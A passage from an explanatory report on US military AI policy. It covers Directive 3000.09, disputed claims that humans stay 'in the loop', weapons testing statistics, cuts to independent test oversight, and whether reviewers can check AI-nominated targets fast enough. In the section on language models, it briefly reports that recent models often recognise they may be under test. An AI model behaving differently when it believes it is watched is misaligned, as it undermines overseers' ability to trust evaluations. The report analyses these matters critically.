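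Outsiders often can't tell which mode a force used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputed this and said a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. A drone can lose contact after a person has picked its target, so the missing data link does not prove that the drones chose their own targets. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, for example, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could carry on without a radio signal.

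### "Always in the loop"

American officials have described a stricter rule than the one in the directive. The Department of Defense official who spoke to NOTUS in 2026 also said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The words "in the loop" do not appear in the directive. It allows the department to approve weapons with nobody in the loop, and it exempts some supervised weapons from that approval process.

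The official's claim also misdescribes practice, unless "in the loop" covers almost any human involvement. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems often have an automatic mode in which the computer picks targets and fires faster than a person could. The people supervising these systems are "on the loop".

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a March 2026 video about the war with Iran, reported by DefenseScoop: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Cooper was describing only how his command used AI tools in that campaign, and he may well have been right that a person gave each order. As of July 2026 there were no reports of the United States using fully autonomous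 weapons to attack, although Just Security notes that the department had not directly denied using them. The directive would not stop a later commander from using an approved weapon differently.

The confusion predates the Iran war. In February 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the colonel "simply wrong". Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS in 2026 that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions on force, which suggests that the existing rules do not already guarantee a human decision.

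### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore does not cover software that breaks into an enemy's air defence computers, or a surveillance drone that decides by itself where to fly and what to film, even if the drone's pictures lead to a strike. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has had an active role in American drone strikes.

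The most important exclusion is for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It appears to cover targeting software such as Maven. However, the directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary. That definition includes the equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs to work, so a lawyer could argue that the software that supplies a missile's targets is part of the missile system. In practice, CSIS writes, people still interpret the category in terms of the "effector", the drone or munition that does the damage.

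As a result, whether the directive covers a computer's suggestion of a target seems to depend, oddly, on where the computer is. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising selected targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If a drone's own computer suggests a launcher as a target to its operator, the rules on understandable controls and realistic testing apply to that function. If a server in a headquarters suggests the same launcher, and an officer then sends a missile to its coordinates, the directive covers the missile but probably not the suggestion. The missile needs no senior review either, because a person selected its target.

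AI speeds up the step that the directive leaves out more than any other. Cooper said that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That figure shows how many strikes a force can carry out in a day while its officials say that a human makes each decision, but not how many of the targets software had proposed.

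Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio. The person pressing the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Under the directive, senior officials consider something similar for an autonomous weapon when they check that people have been shown to be able to exercise judgment, but the directive does not require anyone to check this for Maven.

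Newer software will make the boundary harder to draw. The company Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall under the directive.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would extend the standard to planning, forbidding the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection. These records would help an investigator more than repeating the "appropriate" standard would.

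### "Appropriate", "context-appropriate" and "meaningful"

Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. As usually understood, it requires that a person have enough information, time and means to decide on an attack. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that prevents harm.

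The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks. The 2023 revision of the directive also deleted several uses of it, including a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about what control meant and how it differed from judgment. This concern has some merit, because nobody controls a fire-and-forget missile after launch, and few people want to ban those. But the deleted phrase referred to an enemy taking over the weapon, and the meaning of "control" was clear enough there.

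Human Rights Watch also complains that the directive does not explain what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The second complaint is only partly right. The three signatories decide for weapons that go through senior review, and the decision for exempt weapons falls mainly to the armed service that develops the weapon and certifies its operators. But the directive does not require either group to publish its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether "appropriate" means the same thing for every weapon.

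British policy falls between the two phrases. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits before it operates. For example, the ministry says, a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. The policy could therefore allow any of the loitering munition's three modes, depending on the context.

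In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others under limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them, provided a person could supervise and intervene. In practice this is a demanding version of meaningful human control. It might be acceptable for a munition in search mode over empty desert to attack the launcher if someone could still call it off. The same attack probably would not be acceptable beside a town, and a munition that searched for enemy soldiers would be unacceptable anywhere.

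Just Security points out that "meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", and replacing one word with the other would change little by itself. The substantive disagreement is over whether some weapons should be banned regardless of what reviewing officials think. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, while the American directive allows such weapons after senior review.

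One practical advantage of requiring "meaningful" control is that violations are easier to show. If the standard is that a person has the information, time and means to decide, an investigator can ask how many seconds the operator had and what evidence was on the screen. Showing that a level of judgment was not "appropriate" is much harder when the government's position is that the right level always depends on the circumstances.

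### The nuclear exception

Governments have accepted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

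These are political pledges, with no treaty behind them and no agreed way to check that a state keeps them. It was also hard to get more states to adopt them. The United States included the commitment in its February 2023 declaration on military AI but removed it from the version that other states endorsed that November.

The American pledge of 2022 is broader than the understanding with China because it includes the word "informing". A president deciding whether to retaliate relies on warning systems that report an incoming attack. If an AI system wrongly reports one, a human still decides, but on the basis of the machine's error and with only minutes to question it. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to Liang, it leaves out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand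 had proposed in a separate bill. Even for nuclear weapons, the proposed law would protect human control over the final decision more firmly than over the steps that lead up to it.

### Can people exercise judgment before the launch?

Defenders of the American standard argue that a commander can make the important judgment before the moment of attack, by limiting what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

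The loitering munition shows why this argument deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose its software mistakes 1 lorry in 200 for a missile launcher, and a commander sends it in search mode to watch a road for half an hour. If 100 lorries pass and no launcher does, the munition has about a 39 percent chance of attacking a lorry, assuming its errors are independent. Over an hour, with 200 lorries, the chance rises to about 63 percent. On a desert track where only two lorries pass, it is about 1 percent. A commander who chooses the track over the road protects civilians far more than an operator who glances at each target and agrees with the software.

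The argument gets weaker as conditions change after launch. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to strike a formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The mission was semi-autonomous because the commander had selected that formation. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the selected group or choosing new targets themselves. One of the tanks may also have stopped beside an apartment block, where the commander would never have approved a strike.

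The requirement to break off or request further input helps only if the weapon can detect that something has changed. A munition can measure time and its own position, so it can stay within a limit of 30 minutes or ten square kilometres. It has much more difficulty detecting that a family has taken shelter behind the launcher or that the crew is trying to surrender. If it has also lost its radio link, it can't request input.

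Judgment before launch is therefore a good safeguard for short attacks on distinctively military objects in places with few civilians, such as shooting down missiles approaching a ship at sea. It works poorly for long searches near towns, and worse for attacks on people. The directive does not confine autonomous weapons to the easier cases. It leaves the three signatories to decide which limits are enough. To decide that in the example, they would need to know how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher on that kind of road.

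## What can testing show before a system is used?

Before officials approve a munition that hunts missile launchers by itself, they need to know how often its software mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Engineers try to find out through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. Lawyers then rely on the results in a weapons review, which examines whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully.

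### From specification to legal review

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification for the launcher software requires that, in daylight drone video, it find 95 percent of launchers and mislabel no more than 1 lorry in 200. Engineers can verify this by running the software on labelled images it was not trained on. Validation checks whether a system built to that specification would meet its users' needs. If the unit using the software works mostly at night, the software could pass verification but fail validation.

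In developmental testing, engineers who are still building the system vary the altitude, dust and camouflage to find faults while they are cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished system in conditions close to those of combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires even operational tests of cybersecurity to include representative users and a representative environment, which can extend to maintainers, help desks, enemy cyber threats and other systems that exchange data with the one under test. By the same logic, a test of the launcher software should use tired analysts on a night shift rather than the engineers who wrote it.

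A change to the system restarts part of this sequence. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must check that an update to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has not weakened its critical safety features, and look for any new behaviors. A large change may require another operational test of the whole system. If the update substantially alters an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or expected surroundings, the weapon may also need a new senior review.

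The legal duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It obliges parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It prescribes no procedure and doesn't require states to publish the result. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026). They point out that people use "review" for several processes. Lawyers examine whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon, senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon satisfies Directive 3000.09, and testers establish what the weapon can do. All of them need the same evidence. For example, a lawyer cannot judge whether a munition distinguishes launchers from lorries without the test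 results.

Passing a weapons review does not make every later attack lawful. A munition may pass because it has a lawful use over open desert, but a commander could still use it unlawfully beside a town. Targeting software is arguably a "means or method of warfare" that needs a review under Article 36, but the American directive requires legal reviews only for weapon systems.

### What the directive asks tests to show

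The directive calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will cope with an enemy who adapts, stay within the commander's limits, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences. Its definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. If a munition attacks a lorry because the enemy disguised it or the operator misread the screen, that counts as a failure even if the code ran as designed.

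The directive is much vaguer about how many failures are too many. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and sensibly adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a force could achieve by never attacking anything. But it gives no number for "acceptable". It says the standard of testing should match the potential consequences of an unintended attack, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

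These testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them. They probably don't apply to targeting software such as Maven.

The Department of Defense's guidance on testing AI covers more than weapons, so a team that builds targeting software can follow it even where the directive does not bind the team. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and for live-fire testing, in which testers use real munitions to see what a weapon destroys and what it survives. Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and the department finished one on autonomous systems that September.

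The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from its office for developmental testing, acknowledges that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI systems and that the methods and tools are still emerging. The office wants repeated evaluation of autonomous systems as their capabilities grow, because removing the operator creates new problems for testers.

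### How much a clean record proves

If the launcher software has a true failure rate of *p*, the probability that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers observe no mistakes, statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would make that result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

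After 300 clean trials, the bound is therefore 1 percent. Software that fails in 1 percent of trials would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 300 without a mistake, so the testers have not ruled out that failure rate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean trials. The last column of the table assumes a team that can run 20 trials a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong results per 1,000 at that rate | Days of testing |
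|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50 | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 15 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1,500 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the testers would have no evidence that it is. If they expect any errors, they need to plan for more trials than the table lists. One error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and getting back to 1 percent takes about 475 trials in total, with no further errors.

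A small test can make a system look more reliable than it is. The munition that mistakes 1 in 200 lorries for a launcher would have about a 61 percent chance of making no mistakes in a test with 100 lorries. Testers would need to show it about 600 lorries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake.

Whether a 1 percent bound is good enough depends on how often forces use the system. If software had proposed all 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran campaign, and people had caught none of its errors, a 1 percent error rate would have meant 10 wrong targets.

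Recorded video can supply many test images without the cost of live trials. Twenty minutes of drone footage at 25 frames a second contains 30,000 images, which would be enough to reach the last row of the table if each counted as a separate trial. But the footage might show the same six lorries in the same light. The test would then be closer to six trials than to 30,000, because software that recognises a lorry in one frame will usually recognise it in the next. Simulation has a similar weakness if the simulated lorries all come from a few models.

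### When war differs from the test

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, including the mix of vehicles. Suppose the software finds every launcher and mislabels 1 lorry in 200 as a launcher. On a test range with 100 launchers and 100 lorries, fewer than 1 percent of its nominations would be wrong. On a road with 1 launcher among 1,000 lorries, the same error rate would lead it to nominate the launcher and about five lorries, so roughly five out of six nominations would be wrong.

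A system's performance may also get worse when smoke, snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar model of lorry changes what the software receives. The ICRC warns that training data can lose its value soon after fighting starts, and the same is true of test data. A system might keep scoring very well on a pre-war test set long after the vehicles on the road had changed.

Enemy deception is harder to test for because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose the software fails on 1 in 1,000 camouflage patterns. A test of 300 randomly chosen patterns would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time. An enemy who discovered the weakness could paint such a pattern on every launcher, and the software would fail to detect nearly all the launchers. Testers can look for such weaknesses by playing the enemy and trying to fool the system, which is far more useful here than random sampling. This gives them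 a list of tricks that work, but no reliable estimate of how often the system will fail in war.

Frequent updates create a different problem, because a clean test record strictly applies only to the version tested. Wood and Hamilton note that models in the field benefit from retraining on current data from the war, but that testing can take longer than a developer needs to produce the next version. Small changes to the data or training process can also change a model's behaviour significantly. If a developer releases a new version every week, a team running 20 trials a day can complete only 140 before the next one, and even a clean run would leave an upper bound of about 2 percent on the failure rate. Testers could carry over some confidence from earlier versions, but only by assuming that the update broke nothing that used to work.

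The directive requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction, however, also needs testing. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. This could save months of rework if an adviser spots a problem early, but it wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed to establish a low error rate.

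The people using the software can also behave differently in war than in testing. Suppose 10 percent of its nominations are wrong. If analysts in the operational test have a minute to check each nomination and catch eight errors in ten, 2 percent of all nominations are errors they miss. If analysts in battle have five seconds and catch only three errors in ten, the figure rises to 7 percent without any change to the software. Testers would predict this only if they had reproduced the pace of the battle.

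### Why language models are harder to test

Before testers can count a general-purpose language model's failures, they have to agree on what counts as one. This is simpler for software that only looks for launchers, because each of its answers is right or wrong. A language model can be given many different tasks, and a task may have many acceptable answers. For example, a planner might ask for a summary of what has changed around a town in the past week. Many different summaries would be acceptable, and the most dangerous mistake might be leaving out a report that families had moved into a building beside a launcher.

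Nobody can write a full specification for such a model, so engineers cannot fully verify it. Users can phrase a request in endless ways, and the same request may get different answers on different days, so a few thousand trials cover very little of what could happen in use. Recent models also often show signs of identifying a situation as a possible test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

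Developers can make the problem easier by giving the model a narrower job. If it may only retrieve intelligence reports and must link every statement to one of them, testers can count the wrong links and use the 3/*n* rule again. That would also fit the American principle that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses. But *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security, pushes towards general use. It calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay".

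The order directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, it should help testers, because a supplier could not quietly replace the model they examined.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The armed services do much of this testing themselves, and an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees their tests of important weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, and its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. This history comes from an August 2026 letter by members of the congressional armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

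On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that civilian posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The total was still 45 in January 2026.

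The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing, cancellations and mergers. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff said they had taken on more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields. They believed this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The order also halted a support contract, which disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also cited a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times. This matters particularly for autonomous weapons, because the directive includes jamming and spoofing among the failures that testers are to consider.

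This evidence has limits. Much of it comes from staff of the office that lost the posts, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. GAO reported no case of a weapon reaching troops with a defect the office had missed. That is only mildly reassuring, because the cuts also left fewer people to document such a defect.

Fast-track programmes get the least independent scrutiny. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for fielding new equipment quickly. Its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The directive's testing rules would still apply to an autonomous weapon bought this way, but often nobody outside the service buying it would check the tests.

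The administration has proposed a further cut of two-thirds to funding for operational test and evaluation, from $336 million in fiscal 2026 to $112 million in fiscal 2027, according to the department's budget tables, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). At the same time, Liang points out, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office new duties for testing autonomous weapons.

The Office of Senator Warren says that by the end of July 2026 the department had removed all the unclassified annual test reports from the testing office's website. Those reports were one of the few ways for the public to learn that a weapon had done badly in its tests.

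### New test standards, but no pass marks yet

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act gives the department until 1 June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering matters such as performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) observe that Congress set no performance thresholds and that new frontier models come out many times a year. Several generations of models could therefore enter service before the first assessments are due.

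Another gap is that the definition of a major system covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year, and excludes those used solely for research or testing. The number of users is a poor guide to the harm a system can do. A specialised tool for a few targeting cells of about 20 people each could help select thousands of targets and still have too few users to count as a major system. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the department would assess such systems.

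NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials. The order provides for publishing the methods only "where appropriate". It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Common methods would let officials compare two targeting systems fairly, which is hard when each supplier designs its own test. Officials would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable for each use.

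### The case for faster testing

Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said that an internal review had found redundant work in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons. It promised savings of more than $300 million a year. That seems too high given the budget tables, which put the whole account for operational test and evaluation at $349 million in fiscal 2025. The proposed two-thirds cut would save about $224 million.

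The broader argument is that delay also carries risk, because a weapon still in testing protects nobody and troops may die without it. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The department's January 2026 AI strategy applied the same reasoning to AI, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means a mismatch between what an AI system does and what its users intend.

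This argument is strongest for updates in the middle of a war. If the enemy has changed its camouflage, the old model may be making more mistakes every day, and a month of careful testing could lead to more deaths than a slightly flawed update would. The argument is weaker for a system that forces have never used. NSPM-11 says that AI can enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians". If that is true of a particular system, delay harms civilians too, but only testing can show whether it is true.

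Testing can also become faster without becoming less thorough. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers in its plans for buying weapons, test in repeated rounds, seek regular input from users and use digital twins, detailed virtual copies of a system. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from members of Congress.

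## Can people check targets as fast as AI proposes them?

Even a well-tested targeting system makes some errors, and the people who review the targets it proposes have to catch them. Critics say reviewers no longer have enough time, but this complaint combines three separate problems. A headquarters may receive more proposed targets than its staff can check. A ship's crew may have only seconds before a missile hits. Automated systems on opposing sides may react to each other before any commander can step in. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

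### More nominations than people can check

On the first day of the Iran war, US forces hit 1,000 or more targets with Maven's help, ten times as many as had been possible before the software, according to CSIS. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. If each review took 30 minutes, the work would take 500 hours, and the force would need about 21 teams working at all times, or 63 teams in eight-hour shifts. If each team had an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer, about 190 people would be needed just to review targets.

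The 86 seconds is an average for an imaginary team, and it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking. A force that plans a war can check its fixed targets beforehand. One team working around the clock could give 1,000 of them 30 minutes each in three weeks. But such checks go out of date when fighters leave a building and civilians return.

The list of targets checked in advance also runs out. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described this in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held more than three months into the war. He said that about two weeks into every American conflict, the staff start hearing demands to find more targets. More of the work is then dynamic targeting, in which the whole process from nomination to approval can take "single-digit minutes".

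Suppose 100 nominations arrive each hour and the reviewers can check 60. The backlog grows by 40 an hour. After a 12-hour shift, 480 nominations are waiting, and a new one at the end of the queue will wait eight hours. A mobile missile launcher will be gone by then. If one team has been spending a minute on each nomination, the commander can keep up by cutting that to 36 seconds, adding two-thirds more reviewers, or discarding 40 of every 100 nominations, some of which will be real launchers. Shortening the checks is the most tempting choice because it has no immediate drawback and people outside the targeting cell are unlikely to notice.

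A cell also needs spare capacity because nominations come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, a nomination takes on average 1/(*c* − *a*) hours from arrival to the end of its check, where *c* is the number of checks the cell can do in an hour and *a* is the number of nominations that arrive in an hour. With a capacity of 60 and 30 arrivals, the average is two minutes. With 57 arrivals it is 20 minutes, even though arrivals are still below capacity. Prompt checks may therefore depend on having reviewers who look idle half the time.

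Hurried checks can let through a larger share of the errors, and more nominations multiply the harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors leave 10 wrong targets on the list, while reviewers who catch 20 percent leave 40. If faster software produces 5,000 nominations with the same share of errors, and the extra load lowers the reviewers' catch rate from 80 to 20 percent, they leave 200 wrong targets. That is 20 times as many errors from five times as many nominations. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a force can't judge a faster system by its error rate alone.

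### The published figures on speed and staffing

The best-known staffing comparison is between a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven and an Iraq-war cell that could draw on more than 2,000 staff. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

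The study explains how the Army and its suppliers built Maven but deliberately omits the details of how forces use it, so it doesn't provide the error rates missing from CSIS's account. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. They tested whether the cell could quickly find targets, get approval and pass them to a firing unit. Exercises on a practice range reveal little about how often tired reviewers would approve a strike on a house with a family inside.

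Probasco also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. People can catch a machine's faults if they have time and someone to report them to. But the development cycle lasted 90 days, and a reviewer has much less time during a battle.

Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 split that work and each person decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Spending 30 minutes on each decision would take 500 reviewers working at the same time.

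The newest figures are higher still. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and can process 5,000 with them, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, as reported by GZERO Media (2026). At 5,000 a day, a single team would have about 17 seconds for each target, and 30-minute reviews would need 105 teams. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain in speed from language models, but that figure comes from an anonymous official in Manson's book, so it isn't independent confirmation. Processing a target also doesn't necessarily mean nominating it for attack, and US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day.

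The number of Maven users is growing too. It was reportedly more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, though most of them presumably never approve a strike. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026, Stanley (2026), the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, said that the question about AI-enabled warfare was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. The public figures on how well it works describe speed, staffing and users, not targeting accuracy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who spoke on the same panel as Shanahan, said that the rate of targeting errors in the Iran war either was classified or had not been calculated.

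### What a check needs besides time

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses spoke about military AI at a hearing in Congress. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists them as coming from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. In the notice, the commission asked whether existing law is sufficient and raised concerns about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

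According to Oliverio, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Anna Mysyshyn, of the Institute for Innovative Governance, said reviewers often lack information, time and the ability to challenge a recommendation. A longer review would give them only the time. A reviewer who can see only what the software shows can do little more in half an hour than in 86 seconds.

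Earlier in the year, Feldstein, another of the witnesses, had asked at the Council on Foreign Relations how much time makes a human review meaningful, whether "seventy seconds" or a couple of minutes. Feldstein also called for studies after each campaign of how many AI-generated targets were legitimate. Human Rights Watch, whose deputy director for technology was also a witness, had already called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). A moratorium would stop AI from generating targets in large numbers, but it would also give up any gain in accuracy from AI. Without the studies Feldstein wants, nobody outside government can say how large that gain is.

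A reviewer first needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI that proposed the target. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical Australian commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. The commander's lawyer has 30 of those seconds, and the screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The first of the article's five proposed questions for the lawyer is whether the target is lawful on the evidence they hold "independent of the AI".

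The confidence score is no substitute for such evidence, because the same model produced it. Even if the score is accurate, 6 in every 100 nominations with that score are wrong, and a reviewer can't tell from the score which 6. If the enemy has found a way to fool the model, the wrong targets may be the ones with high scores.

The article also suggests that a second person should approve the riskier strikes. This helps far more if the second person uses a different source of evidence. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of the 50 wrong nominations in the earlier example, and their mistakes are unrelated, the first misses 10 and the second misses 2 of those. If both look at the same blurred image with the same yellow box on it, the second may miss all 10.

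Two Democrats and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That rule could be hard to apply when AI has already sorted most of the intelligence. For example, a drone's raw video might count as a non-AI source, but an analyst may have opened that video only because the software recommended it.

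Reviewers also need to see what a nomination is based on. They usually can't follow the inner workings of a neural network, but the system can easily display which sensors contributed, when they recorded the data, which version of the model produced the label, and which reports contradict it. The age of the data may be the most useful of these. Feldstein said reviewers should ask how old the information is and whether a building's use has changed since it was put on the list. Showing the date on the screen would prompt them to ask this within a second or two.

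Finally, reviewers need to be free to refuse. The Cove's article ends with a reminder to officers: "You can say no." Saying no is harder in a headquarters that measures success by the number of targets hit, because each refusal looks like poor work. Shanahan objected to boasting about 1,000 targets a day, and said a force might need to hit only ten if they were the right ten. He also worried that pressure for more targets could lead people to rubber-stamp them.

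The procedure should also specify what happens to a nomination that nobody has reviewed by its deadline. If it expires, an overloaded cell will miss some real launchers. If it goes forward unless somebody objects, overload will lead to strikes that nobody has checked. Officials who say that a human makes the final decision are promising that unreviewed nominations will expire, but a cell under pressure can drift towards unchecked strikes by approving everything near its deadline.

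David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The distinction is sensible, but an organisation chart can't show which of the two is happening in a targeting cell. It would help to know how often reviewers reject nominations, and how often they reject ones that a tester has deliberately made wrong. A cell that approves every nomination may have excellent software, but if it also approves the planted errors, the software is effectively in control.

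### Too few seconds to react

Missile defence has a different time limit, set by the speed of the incoming weapon, and adding officers to the control room doesn't extend it. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, it arrives in 25. If the ship's defences need 10 of those seconds to fire and hit the missile, the crew has 15 left to notice the alarm, decide whether it is real and act.

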